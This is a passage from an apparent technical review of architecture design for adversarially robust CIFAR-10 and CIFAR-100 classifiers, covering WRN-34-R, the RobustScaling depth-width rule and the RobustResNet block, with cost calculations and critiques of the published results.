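Huang, Wang and colleagues tested width by narrowing one stage at a time to a widening factor of 8, 6, 4 or 2, instead of searching the full grid. Narrowing stage 1 or 2 reduced robust accuracy until the factor reached 4, and going down to 2 made little further difference. Narrowing stage 3 improved robust accuracy.

| Widening factors | Parameters | FLOPs, formula | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
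|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.16M | 7.1G | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 33.80M | 6.2G | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10-10-6 | 24.10M | 5.6G | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05M | 5.1G | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 12.66M | 4.8G | 86.79% | 53.95% |

They chose 10-10-4. It is about as robust as the 9-7-1 network, with 5 million fewer parameters and, by the formula, 36% less computation.

The saving over WRN-34-10 depends heavily on what one counts. With five blocks in every stage, the cost formulas give

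$$\text{Parameters: } 5\,(4{,}608 \cdot 10^2 + 18{,}432 \cdot 10^2 + 73{,}728 \cdot 4^2) \approx 17.4\text{M, against } 48.4\text{M}$$

$$\text{FLOPs: } 4.72\text{M} \times 5\,(10^2 + 10^2 + 4^2) \approx 5.1\text{G, against } 7.1\text{G}$$

Parameters fall by 64% but FLOPs by only 28%. Reducing the factor from 10 to 4 removes 84% of both in the last stage, but that stage has about three quarters of the network's parameters and only a third of its FLOPs. Activations, which track running time better than FLOPs do, fall by just 9% because the last stage has the smallest feature maps. The 10-10-4 network is therefore much smaller than WRN-34-10 but probably not much faster to train.

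### Combining the depth and width settings

Since a shorter last stage and a narrower one had each helped, Huang, Wang and colleagues tried combining them by pairing each of the five best depth settings with each of the five width settings in the table above. None of the 25 pairings beat the 10-10-4 width setting with its original five blocks per stage. They reached about the same robust accuracy, 54%, but needed more computation.

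The paper reports that the 7-9-3 network with widths 10-10-4 uses "2 times more" FLOPs than WRN-34-10, but this looks like a mistake. The FLOPs formula gives 7.8 billion for the 7-9-3 network and 7.1 billion for WRN-34-10, an increase of 10%. The increase over the 10-10-4 network is 53%, which is still a lot of extra computation for no gain in robustness.

Their explanation is that the last stage can lose only so much capacity before the network no longer learns properly. They had tested two extreme cases. Removing the last stage altogether cost 2 points of robust accuracy relative to WRN-34-10. A network with depths 5-5-1 and widths 10-10-2 kept a last stage, but a tiny one, and scored about 52%, the same as WRN-34-10. (They say it has 70% fewer parameters. Counting its convolutions gives 75%.)

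Counting the weights in the last stage of each network gives a rough test of this explanation:

| Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Weights in last stage | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 35.2M | 51.4% to 52.0% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 6.1M | 54.3% |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 5.7M | 54.0% |
| 7-9-3 | 10-10-4 | 3.8M | about 54% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-2 | 1.7M | 54.0% |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-4 | 1.4M | about 54% |
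| 5-5-1 | 10-10-2 | 0.6M | about 52% |
| 5-5-0 | 10-10 | none | about 50% |

The explanation fits the last two rows. The 5-5-1 network has four fewer blocks in the last stage than the 5-5-5 network with widths 10-10-2 but is otherwise identical, and it is about 2 points less robust.

It fits the 25 pairings less well. The paper reports about 54% for the group, the same as either cut alone, although their last stages ranged from about 20 million weights down to 0.6 million. Four of the pairings have a last stage as small as the 5-5-1 network's, which scored only about 52%. Either their extra blocks in the first two stages made up for the small last stage, or some of the pairings scored below the group figure. A simpler explanation for the lack of any gain is that shortening and narrowing the last stage remove the same excess capacity, so making the second cut brings no further improvement.

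The pairings give no clear sign that more capacity in the first two stages improves robustness. The 7-9-3 network has six more blocks in those stages than the 10-10-4 network and the same widths, but it was no more robust.

Huang, Lu and colleagues later described this experiment as an unsuccessful attempt to find a compound scaling rule, but it was a narrow one. The five width settings were WRN-34-10's own and four that changed only the last stage, so five of the 25 pairings repeated networks from the depth search. Huang, Wang and colleagues did not make the whole network deeper and narrower, or compare different splits between depth and width at fixed FLOPs. Their result shows that the effects of two ways of shrinking the last stage are not additive. It leaves open whether a joint rule for the whole network would work.

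### Growing the network to WRN-34-R

After the pairings failed, Huang, Wang and colleagues kept five blocks per stage and scaled the 10-10-4 network by width alone, multiplying all three widening factors by the same ratio.

At half width, the network had 4.27 million parameters and 54.07% robust accuracy. It was more robust than WRN-34-10, with less than a tenth of its parameters and, by the formula, 18% of its FLOPs. Larger versions were only slightly more robust, scoring 54.99% at the original width, 55.33% at 1.5 times that width and 55.35% at twice that width. Going from 1.5 times to twice the original width raised computation by 78% and robust accuracy by 0.02 points.

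The largest version, WRN-34-R, has widening factors of 20-20-8 and 68.1 million parameters, and it needs 19.1 billion FLOPs. It was compared with WRN-34-12, which has about as many parameters, under four training methods. Two of these are MART, which puts more weight on images that the network misclassifies, and robust self-training (RST), which adds 500,000 extra images. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

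| Training method | WRN-34-12, PGD-20 | WRN-34-R, PGD-20 | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 53.09% | 55.35% | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 56.01% | 57.66% | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 57.95% | 59.13% | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| RST with extra images | 65.56% | 66.51% | 60.96% | 61.56% |

WRN-34-R came out ahead in every comparison, but with plain adversarial training its lead was 2.3 points under PGD-20 and only 0.9 under AutoAttack. Huang, Wang and colleagues had selected the shape using PGD-20 scores after plain adversarial training, so the 2.3-point figure is the most likely to overstate its advantage.

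WRN-34-R also uses about twice as much computation as WRN-34-12. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both with TRADES and included WRN-46-14, an ordinary wide residual network whose 18.6 billion FLOPs nearly match those of WRN-34-R. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R scored 53.23%, WRN-34-12 51.97% and WRN-46-14 52.63%. WRN-34-R therefore leads by 1.3 points at equal parameters but by only 0.6 at roughly equal FLOPs. On CIFAR-100, its lead falls from 0.8 points to 0.03. The extra computation may therefore account for half of the advantage on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. WRN-34-R is still much smaller than WRN-46-14, which has 128 million parameters.

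Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width also helped three other kinds of network on CIFAR-10, although the gains under PGD-20 were small. VGG-11, an older design without skip connections, improved by 0.5 points with 37% fewer parameters. DenseNet-121, whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, improved by 0.4 points. A network designed by automated search improved by 0.8 points with less than half the parameters. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage, enlarged to restore its original parameter count, raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 30.48% to 31.14%. This comparison again matched parameters but not FLOPs.

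The training recipe can outweigh gains of this size. In April 2026, WRN-34-R ranked 25th on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, with 61.56%. A version with averaged weights ranked 24th with 62.54%. A WRN-28-10 from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) ranked just above them with 62.76%, though it needs only about a quarter as many FLOPs.

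### The Lipschitz bound

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their results with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. A small $L$ makes it harder for a small perturbation to change the predicted class.

Each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm (the largest singular value of its weight matrix), and ReLU does not stretch it further. The constant for the whole network is therefore at most the product of these norms. For independent Gaussian weights, random matrix theory limits the expected norm of each layer, which gives

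$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

where $n$ is the number of layers, $h_j$ the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. In the version for convolutions, channel counts replace the widths, and each square root is also multiplied by roughly the side length of the feature map. According to the bound, wider and deeper networks can be less stable. Adversarial training still needs capacity, so the group argues that a good design has to balance the two.

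The Gaussian assumption is a weak point. The paper supports it with a plot of the distribution of weights in three layers of a trained WRN-34-10. Such a plot can show that the weights look Gaussian, but not that they are independent, and training probably makes them depend on one another.

More importantly, the bound gives no reason to single out the last stage. Narrowing any stage from 10 to 4 multiplies the factor of each of its layers by about 0.63. If the weights have a similar spread everywhere, a layer in stage 1 of a uniform network has a factor about twice as large as one in stage 3, because its feature maps are four times as wide. Removing blocks from stage 1 should then lower the bound the most, but in the experiments this made networks less robust.

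Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this mismatch and measure the constant directly. For each test image, they used PGD to look for the perturbation that gave the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size, then averaged these ratios. Shrinking stage 3 lowered the average and made predictions harder to change. Narrowing stage 1 lowered it only within stage 1. Narrowing stage 2 lowered it for the whole network but did not improve robustness, so a lower constant is not enough to make a network more robust. They suggest that stage 3 matters most because it is closest to the output.

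The measurements describe the last-stage effect better than the bound does, but they explain less than they seem to. Both the measurements and robust accuracy come from attacking the network, so they are certain to be related. The measured constant also depends on the scale of the outputs, so halving every output would halve the constant without changing any prediction.

The bound is an even worse guide to dividing a compute budget between depth and width. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by another factor, so it grows exponentially with depth, while each factor grows only with the square root of width. For example, WRN-28-10 uses about as much compute as a network with sixteen blocks per stage and widening factor 5. Halving the width multiplies each factor by about 0.71, but the deeper network has roughly four times as many factors. Ignoring skip connections, the deeper network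 has the higher bound whenever the factors in WRN-28-10 exceed about 1.6, so it should usually be less stable.

In experiments, however, deeper and narrower networks have been more robust. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, WRN-46-15 reached 0.96 points higher robust accuracy than the shallower and wider WRN-28-20, or 0.66 points higher with additional training data. Both took about five hours to train, and their calculated FLOPs and parameter counts differ by less than 2%. Huang, Lu and colleagues also found that deep, narrow networks are more robust at equal FLOPs, and they based RobustScaling on that result.

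## RobustScaling, the rule of seven parts depth to three parts width

Huang, Lu and colleagues wanted a rule that sets the depths $D_1, D_2, D_3$ and widening factors $W_1, W_2, W_3$ of a three-stage wide residual network for any compute budget. They allowed seven depths and eight widening factors per stage, which makes 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. Testing every combination would have meant adversarially training 175,616 networks, so they varied depth alone, then width alone, and finally the balance between depth and width at a fixed number of FLOPs.

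### The depth and width sweeps

In the depth sweep, each stage had 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks. In the width sweep, each stage had a widening factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained every network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 100 epochs. They measured robust accuracy mainly with CW-40, a 40-step attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Its loss, which Carlini and Wagner devised, compares the network's score for the correct class with its highest score for any other class. CW-40 is harder to resist than PGD-20 but easier than AutoAttack, and WRN-28-10's robust accuracy of 53.15% against it falls between its results against the other two.

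They calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between network size and robust accuracy, and found 0.561 for the depth sweep and 0.220 for the width sweep. From this they concluded that there were "no substantial correlations" between depth or width and robustness.

The phrase suits the width figure but not the depth figure. Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs in which the larger network is more robust minus the share in which it is less robust. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.561 means that the deeper network was more robust in about 78% of pairs. For width, the figure is 61%, where chance would give 50%. With normally distributed data, the two τ values would correspond to ordinary correlation coefficients of about 0.77 and 0.34. Adding blocks usually improved robustness in the sweep by Huang, Lu and colleagues, though they are right that it does not do so automatically.

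Robustness correlates more strongly with depth than with width, even though the width sweep covers a larger range of compute. The deepest network in the depth sweep has 5.5 times as many blocks as the shallowest, and therefore 5.5 times the FLOPs. In the width sweep, the largest network uses 25 times the FLOPs of the smallest, because FLOPs grow with the square of the widening factor. If robustness followed compute, the width sweep should have produced the stronger correlation, so much of the compute added by widening apparently did little for robustness.

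Networks with the same FLOPs also differed considerably in robust accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the distribution of blocks and channels among the stages matters, and used the same two sweeps to find a good distribution.

### How the rule divides depth and width among the stages

At each total depth, Huang, Lu and colleagues ranked the networks by robust accuracy. The best networks had most of their blocks split evenly between the first two stages and fewer in the third, while the worst had most of their blocks in the third. The width sweep gave a similar result. The best networks had a narrow third stage and a particularly wide second stage, and the worst had a wider third stage and a narrower second.

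Averaging over the top-ranked networks at all totals gave the two splits that the rule uses:

$$D_1 : D_2 : D_3 = 2 : 2 : 1, \qquad W_1 : W_2 : W_3 = 2 : 2.5 : 1$$

The last stage is wider than the second ratio suggests because its base channel count is the largest. In channels, the split is 2:5:4.

These splits broadly agree with the 2021 grid search, in which Huang, Wang and colleagues also found that a smaller last stage improved robustness. Their preferred widening factors of 10-10-4 have a ratio of 2.5:2.5:1. They used plain adversarial training and PGD-20, while the 2022 sweeps used TRADES and CW-40, so the advantage of a small last stage is not specific to one training method or attack.

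The comparison of width splits is slightly biased because FLOPs grow with the square of a stage's width, so uneven widths use more FLOPs than even widths with the same total. Widening factors of 11-13-6 and 10-10-10 both add up to 30, but the first set uses 9% more FLOPs. Some of the advantage of the preferred width split could come from this extra compute, although the worst-ranked networks also had uneven widths. The depth ranking is fair because networks with the same total depth use the same FLOPs as long as all stages are equally wide.

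A larger uncertainty is whether the two splits work well together. Huang, Lu and colleagues found the depth split with width fixed and the width split with depth fixed, and then applied both at once. The cost formulas show how much this takes away from the last stage:

| Split | Last stage's share of FLOPs | Last stage's share of parameters | Multiply-adds per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 76% | 146 |
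| Depth 2:2:1, uniform width | 20% | 62% | 197 |
| Uniform depth, width 2:2.5:1 | 9% | 36% | 256 |
| Both | 5% | 22% | 298 |

Each split shrinks the last stage on its own, and together they leave it with about a twentieth of the computation. In the 2021 experiments, making both cuts worked no better than making one, and the same could be true here. Huang, Lu and colleagues kept both splits in place when they varied the overall balance between depth and width, and they published no test of a milder combination.

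The last column of the table shows why they describe their scaled networks as about twice as compact as standard ones. With both splits, a network performs about twice as many multiply-adds per parameter as a uniform network, so at equal FLOPs it has about half the parameters. This holds for any balance between depth and width, so the saving comes entirely from the stage splits, not the seven-to-three ratio.

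### The depth share

To describe the overall balance, Huang, Lu and colleagues defined the depth share as

$$r_D = \frac{\text{total blocks}}{\text{total blocks} + \text{total widening factors}}$$

A larger share means more blocks and fewer channels. They fixed the FLOPs, kept the two stage splits, and varied the share from 0.3 to just under 0.95. The cost formulas give an idea of the networks this range covers at 5 billion FLOPs, before rounding:

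| Depth share | Total blocks | Convolutional layers | Channels in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 11 | 26 | 151 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 43 | 114 |
| 0.70 | 34 | 73 | 86 |
| 0.90 | 85 | 173 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 139 | 282 | 43 |

Huang, Lu and colleagues published curves for 5 and 20 billion FLOPs. In both, robust accuracy under CW-40 rises steadily with the depth share, peaks at a share of about 0.7 and then falls quickly. They rounded this share to the rule's ratio of seven parts depth to three parts width.

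The fall beyond 0.7 looks steep partly because of the scale. The number of blocks triples as the share rises from 0.3 to 0.7, then quadruples from 0.7 to 0.95, a little over half that distance on the axis. At 0.9 the network resembles the very deep, thin residual networks that Zagoruyko and Komodakis criticised in 2016 for their clean accuracy.

The rising part of the curve agrees with an independent result. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, WRN-46-15 (depth share 0.32) was more robust than WRN-28-20 (depth share 0.17) at nearly the same FLOPs. Both networks are uniform, so the deeper one's advantage cannot come from a smaller last stage.

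The exact position of the maximum is less certain. The published curves are fitted, with 95% confidence bands, and a smooth curve is nearly flat around its maximum, so a share of 0.65 or 0.75 would probably do about as well as 0.7. Two budgets that differ by a factor of four are also weak evidence for using the same share at every size, because these curves would not show a slow change in the best share as networks grew.

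### Working out a network for 5 billion FLOPs

With the stage splits and the depth share fixed, only the overall size remains to choose. In terms of the last stage, the depths are $2D_3$, $2D_3$ and $D_3$, and the widening factors are $2W_3$, $2.5W_3$ and $W_3$. Setting the depth share to 0.7 gives

$$\frac{5D_3}{5D_3 + 5.5W_3} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1.5\,D_3 = 3.85\,W_3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_3 \approx 2.57\,W_3$$

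The cost formula for wide residual networks then supplies the second equation:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 4.72\text{M} \times \big(2D_3 \cdot 4W_3^2 + 2D_3 \cdot 6.25W_3^2 + D_3W_3^2\big) = 4.72\text{M} \times 21.5\,D_3W_3^2$$

Substituting $2.57W_3$ for $D_3$ turns this into about $260\text{M} \times W_3^3$. For 5 billion FLOPs, $W_3^3$ must be about 19.2, so $W_3 \approx 2.68$ and $D_3 \approx 6.87$. Before rounding, the depths are 13.7, 13.7 and 6.9, and the widening factors are 5.4, 6.7 and 2.7. Rounding gives depths 14-14-7 and widening factors 5-7-3, the values that Huang, Lu and colleagues list for A1, the smallest of their four settings.

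Putting the rounded values back into the formulas confirms the cost:

$$\text{FLOPs: } 4.72\text{M} \times (14 \cdot 5^2 + 14 \cdot 7^2 + 7 \cdot 3^2) = 4.72\text{M} \times 1{,}099 \approx 5.19\text{G}$$

$$\text{Parameters: } 4{,}608 \cdot 350 + 18{,}432 \cdot 686 + 73{,}728 \cdot 63 \approx 18.9\text{M}$$

Each of the other settings doubles the target. The table compares all four settings with the uniform networks of similar size, using the formulas for every entry.

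| Network | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Depth share | FLOPs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 0.70 | 5.2G | 18.9M |
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 10-10-10 | 0.29 | 5.7G | 38.7M |
| A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 0.68 | 11.0G | 38.7M |
| WRN-34-12 | 5-5-5 | 12-12-12 | 0.29 | 10.2G | 69.7M |
| A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 0.70 | 20.5G | 75.8M |
| WRN-46-14 | 7-7-7 | 14-14-14 | 0.33 | 19.4G | 132.8M |
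| A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 0.69 | 40.8G | 148.1M |
| WRN-70-16 | 11-11-11 | 16-16-16 | 0.41 | 39.9G | 272.5M |

Rounding barely changes the depth share, which stays between 0.68 and 0.70, but it has more effect on the width split. Huang, Lu and colleagues rounded the exact solutions for the last stage's widening factor up from 2.7, 3.4, 4.3 and 5.4 to 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the widths of the four networks average about 1.7:2.3:1 instead of 2:2.5:1. Several of the other values for A2, A3 and A4 also differ from the nearest whole number, by at most one block or one unit of widening factor.

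### How networks grow under the rule

The rule prescribes deep networks, but it does not deepen them especially fast as the FLOP budget increases. FLOPs are proportional to depth times the square of width, so when the ratio of depth to width is constant, they grow with the cube of either one. Doubling the budget therefore multiplies both the number of blocks and the number of channels by the cube root of 2, about 1.26. On a log scale, width accounts for two thirds of each doubling and depth for one third.

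When the image size is fixed, EfficientNet's constants divide compute almost evenly between depth and width. The uniform networks do the same, with about 52% of the additional compute going to depth from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. In how it adds compute to a network, RobustScaling therefore favours width more than the other rules do. It differs from them mainly in its starting point, since A1 already has more blocks than WRN-70-16.

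The difference between the two families narrows with size. WRN-28-10 has about a third as many blocks as A1, while WRN-70-16 has about half as many as A4. If uniform networks kept growing this way, their depth share would eventually reach 0.7 too.

### Adding blocks to widening factors

The depth share adds two quantities with different units, the number of blocks and the widening factor. The widening factor is relative to a base number of channels, and the base of 16, 32 and 64 channels is only a convention. The same network, with the same robustness, would have a different depth share if the base were different. With half as many base channels, A1 would have widening factors 10-14-6 and a depth share of 0.54. With twice as many, its share would be 0.82.

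Applying the rule with a different base gives a different network. If the base channels are 32, 64 and 128, a share of 0.7 and a budget of 5 billion FLOPs give about 22 blocks instead of 34, with channels about 26% wider. Calculated from the original base, this network's share is only 0.54, well below the share at which the published curves peak.

Huang, Lu and colleagues write that RobustScaling can technically scale any architecture, and name VGG and DenseNet as examples. The constant ratio of depth to width carries over, since multiplying both by 1.26 means the same thing in any network. But the value 0.7 does not carry over, because many architectures, including the standard ResNets for ImageNet, have no widening factors, and many have four stages instead of three. For these networks, someone would first have to choose a unit for width and then find the best share again. EfficientNet's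 rule avoids this problem because its constants only multiply the dimensions of a baseline network, but it therefore depends on the proportions of that baseline.

The sum also counts a widening factor of 1 equally in every stage, although it represents four times as many channels in stage 3 as in stage 1. Two networks can therefore have the same depth share and FLOPs but very different shapes. This is not a problem for networks that follow the rule, because their stage splits are fixed, but a depth share of 0.7 is a weak guide to how robust any other network will be.

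### Plain wide residual networks scaled by the rule

The best test of a scaling rule changes only depth and width. Huang, Lu and colleagues ran such a test by building wide residual networks with the usual basic block in the four sizes. These networks, called WRN-A1 to WRN-A4, have the same depths and widths as the RobustResNets, which use a redesigned block. They published the robust accuracy of the WRN-A networks only in plots, so most of the scores below are approximate.

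Uniform scaling improves robustness slowly. Under CW-40, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 53.15% for WRN-28-10 to 53.53% for WRN-34-12, 54.19% for WRN-46-14 and 54.52% for WRN-70-16. This 1.4-point increase takes about 7.5 times as much compute.

According to Huang, Lu and colleagues, WRN-A1 is more robust than WRN-70-16 with about an eighth of its FLOPs and about a fourteenth of its parameters. They describe WRN-A1 as similar in robustness to WRN-34-R, which scored 54.77%. That would put WRN-A1 about 1.6 points ahead of WRN-28-10 at roughly equal FLOPs, a larger gain than uniform scaling achieves over the whole range.

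Huang, Lu and colleagues give the gain as 1.8 points in a plot of CW-40 results and about 2 points in the introduction. In the supplement, they attribute about 2.5 points to scaling alone and say they measured this with AutoAttack, but the published plots of these networks show only CW-40. A gain of about 2 points is a reasonable estimate. It is several times the variation between training runs, since the three runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of 0.33 points under CW-40.

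#### Depth-only and width-only scaling

Huang, Lu and colleagues also compared the rule with what they call independent scaling by depth and by width. These names are misleading. The depth-only networks, with depths of 5-5-2, 6-6-3, 9-8-4 and 14-13-6, have the same widening factors and block totals (12, 15, 21 and 33) as the four uniform networks. They differ only in how the blocks are distributed among the stages.

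The width-only networks follow the same pattern. They keep the uniform depths, and their widening factors of 11-13-6, 13-16-7, 16-18-8 and 18-21-9 add up to the same totals as in the uniform networks. The comparison shows how much one stage split achieves without the other and without the change to a deep, narrow shape. It does not show what happens when a network grows only deeper or only wider, because depth and width grow together from one network to the next in both series.

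In the supplement's results for a small network under CW-40, the compound rule beats depth-only scaling by about 2 points and width-only scaling by about 1 point. If this network is WRN-A1, the depth-only network scored around 53%, no better than the uniform WRN-28-10, and the width-only network scored around 54%. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that moving blocks out of the last stage helps little if the stage stays as wide, and that narrowing it accounts for a good part of the gain.

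The remaining point comes from adding the depth split and raising the depth share from 0.29 to 0.70. By the formula, the compound network uses 16% fewer FLOPs than the width-only one, so extra compute cannot explain the gain. This comparison does not separate the effect of the additional depth from that of cutting the last stage further. The depth-share curves are better evidence because the stage splits are the same at every point, so the rise between depth shares of 0.3 and 0.7 can only come from making the whole network deeper and narrower.

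#### Comparison with WRN-34-R

WRN-34-R, with widening factors of 20-20-8, is the other published network with a reduced last stage. Its depth share is 0.24, lower than that of any uniform network above. Its last stage uses only 7% of the FLOPs, close to WRN-A1's 6%, so the two networks differ mainly in that WRN-34-R is wide and WRN-A1 is deep.

Huang, Lu and colleagues report that WRN-A1 matches WRN-34-R with 3.8 times fewer FLOPs and parameters (the formula for parameters gives 3.7). They also applied the 2021 width rule to the depths of the other uniform networks, because its inventors had published it for only one size. The RobustScaling networks had the best trade-off of robustness against FLOPs and parameters.

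The saving of 3.8 times makes the rule look stronger than it is. WRN-34-R was already well past the point where more width helped. In the 2021 experiments, the narrower 10-10-4 network with the same five blocks per stage was only 0.4 points less robust than WRN-34-R, with a quarter of its FLOPs. This network is almost exactly the size of WRN-A1:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | FLOPs, formula | Parameters, formula |
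|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 5.2G | 18.9M |
| 2021 network | 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 5.1G | 17.4M |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 20-20-8 | 20.4G | 69.7M |

If WRN-A1 is about as robust as WRN-34-R, it should be only slightly more robust than the 10-10-4 network, although it has more than twice as many blocks. The 0.4-point gap was measured with plain adversarial training and PGD-20, so it may differ with TRADES and CW-40. The width-only comparison suggests a gain of about 1 point. Together, the two results suggest that once the last stage is small, a deep and narrow shape adds between half a point and one point at equal FLOPs.

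The deeper networks also need more computing resources than their FLOPs suggest. WRN-A1 produces about 1.8 times as many activations per image as WRN-28-10, and the ratio for the other three sizes is between 1.6 and 1.9. In Dollár and colleagues' experiments on clean accuracy, activations predicted training time better than FLOPs did. If that holds here, the scaled networks take considerably longer to train than uniform networks with the same FLOPs, and part of their advantage disappears at equal running time.

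### Test images and validation images

Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions a validation set, images held out for choosing between designs. Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore probably ranked the networks on the same CIFAR-10 test images that they later used to compare WRN-A1 through WRN-A4 with other networks. They also used the same attack, CW-40, for both the ranking and the comparison. Some features of the rule could suit these particular images or this attack, which would make its advantage look larger than it is.

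The selection effect is probably small for this rule. Someone who picks the best of several hundred networks is likely to pick one that was also lucky. Huang, Lu and colleagues instead averaged the shapes of many highly ranked networks and took the depth share from a fitted curve, so the luck of individual networks largely cancels out. The rule also has few numbers to tune, two for each stage split and one for the depth share. An advantage of 2 points over uniform networks is too large to come from selection alone.

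The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a robust accuracy of about 54% has a sampling error of about half a point. The estimated gain from a deep and narrow shape over a network that already has a small last stage is about the same size. Comparisons between networks tested on the same images are more precise because the networks share much of that error, but a shape chosen on those images keeps any advantage it got from them by chance. Ranking the networks on separate images or testing the plain scaled networks on a second dataset would have made the gain more convincing. The plots of WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 cover only CIFAR-10.

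## RobustResNet-A1 to A4 at equal FLOPs and equal parameter counts

The four RobustResNets have the same depths and widening factors as WRN-A1 to WRN-A4 but use a different residual block. Under AutoAttack, they score about 3 points higher than uniform wide residual networks with the same FLOPs. Because the block and the scaling both changed, this lead cannot be credited to the scaling rule alone. Huang, Lu and colleagues also tried the new block on uniform networks, so readers can estimate how much each change contributes.

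### The redesigned block

Huang, Lu and colleagues call the new block RobustResBlock. It is a bottleneck block with pre-activation, meaning batch normalisation and ReLU come before each convolution instead of after it. Pre-activation made the basic block substantially more robust but had little effect on the bottleneck block.

The RobustResNet block changes the 3×3 convolution in the middle of the bottleneck in two ways. A hierarchical convolution divides the channels into eight slices and processes them in sequence, so that each slice's convolution also receives the previous slice's output. Later slices therefore draw on a larger area of the image. Within each slice, a grouped convolution divides the channels into four groups and connects each output channel only to the inputs in its own group.

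The last addition is a squeeze-and-excitation module, which is common in networks built for clean accuracy. It averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by its resulting number between 0 and 1. In a large bottleneck network on CIFAR-10, the standard module reduced robust accuracy under CW-40 from 55.07% to 54.52%. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspect that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. They added a skip connection that adds the module's input to its output, so the multiplier effectively lies between 1 and 2 and the module can no longer suppress a channel. With this change, robust accuracy rose to 55.95%, and to 56.05% with a smaller module.

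The block keeps ReLU, although Xie and colleagues had found SiLU far better on ImageNet. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared ReLU with three smooth functions on three datasets, tuning the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately for each function. With their standard 100-epoch TRADES training, the smooth functions were no better than ReLU in most cases, but SiLU improved robustness with a 400-epoch recipe on CIFAR-10. The benefit of a smooth activation so depends on the training recipe, which may also explain Xie and colleagues' mixed results on CIFAR-10.

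### What the block costs

The published specifications and parameter counts are enough to calculate how many parameters and FLOPs a block uses. Let $c$ be the number of channels a basic block would have in a given stage, equal to the base channel count times the widening factor.

| Layer | Basic block | RobustResBlock |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3×3, $c$ to $c$ channels: $9c^2$ | 1×1, $4c$ to $2c$ channels: $8c^2$ |
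| Middle convolution | none | 3×3 on $2c$ channels, in slices and groups: about $1.1c^2$ |
| Last convolution | 3×3, $c$ to $c$ channels: $9c^2$ | 1×1, $2c$ to $4c$ channels: $8c^2$ |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | none | $0.5c^2$ |
| Total weights | $18c^2$ | about $17.6c^2$ |

An ordinary 3×3 convolution on $2c$ channels would have $36c^2$ weights. Using eight slices divides this count by eight, and using four groups in each slice divides it by four again. The two blocks therefore need nearly the same amount of computation at a given depth and widening factor, which is why the RobustResNets fit the FLOP budgets of the plain scaled networks.

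However, a RobustResBlock produces about four times as many activations as a basic block. Its convolutions output about $8c$ numbers at each position of the feature map, compared with $2c$ for a basic block. WRN-A1 already produces 1.8 times as many activations as WRN-28-10, so RobustResNet-A1 produces about seven times as many. This probably slows training considerably, and the slices also have to run one after another. Huang, Lu and colleagues compare their networks by FLOPs and parameters, which don't reflect the number of activations or the need to run slices in sequence.

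### Adding the changes one at a time

Huang, Lu and colleagues started from WRN-70-16 and added the changes one by one to measure what each contributes. All five networks have between 38.8 and 39.4 billion FLOPs.

| Block | Parameters | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | CW-40, CIFAR-10 | CW-40, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267M | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 265M | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% | 28.61% |
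| With grouped convolution | 265M | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| With hierarchical convolution | 262M | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% | 29.65% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation and extra skip | 270M | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% | 29.91% |

Together the changes raise accuracy under CW-40 by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, and they also raise clean accuracy. The largest gain comes from the hierarchical convolution on CIFAR-10 and from switching to the bottleneck on CIFAR-100. Grouping contributes the least, adding 0.5 points under CW-40 on CIFAR-10 but nothing under PGD-20.

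The parameter counts imply that the middle of the block also widens, from $c$ channels in the plain bottleneck to $2c$ in the finished block. Slicing and grouping shrank the 3×3 convolution enough that the designers could double its width without exceeding the budget. Part of the gain in the third and fourth rows may therefore come from the extra channels rather than the arrangement of the convolution.

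The plain bottleneck was less robust than the basic block in small networks and more robust only in large ones. With either grouped or hierarchical convolution, the bottleneck was more robust than the basic block across the range of sizes.

### Scores under TRADES

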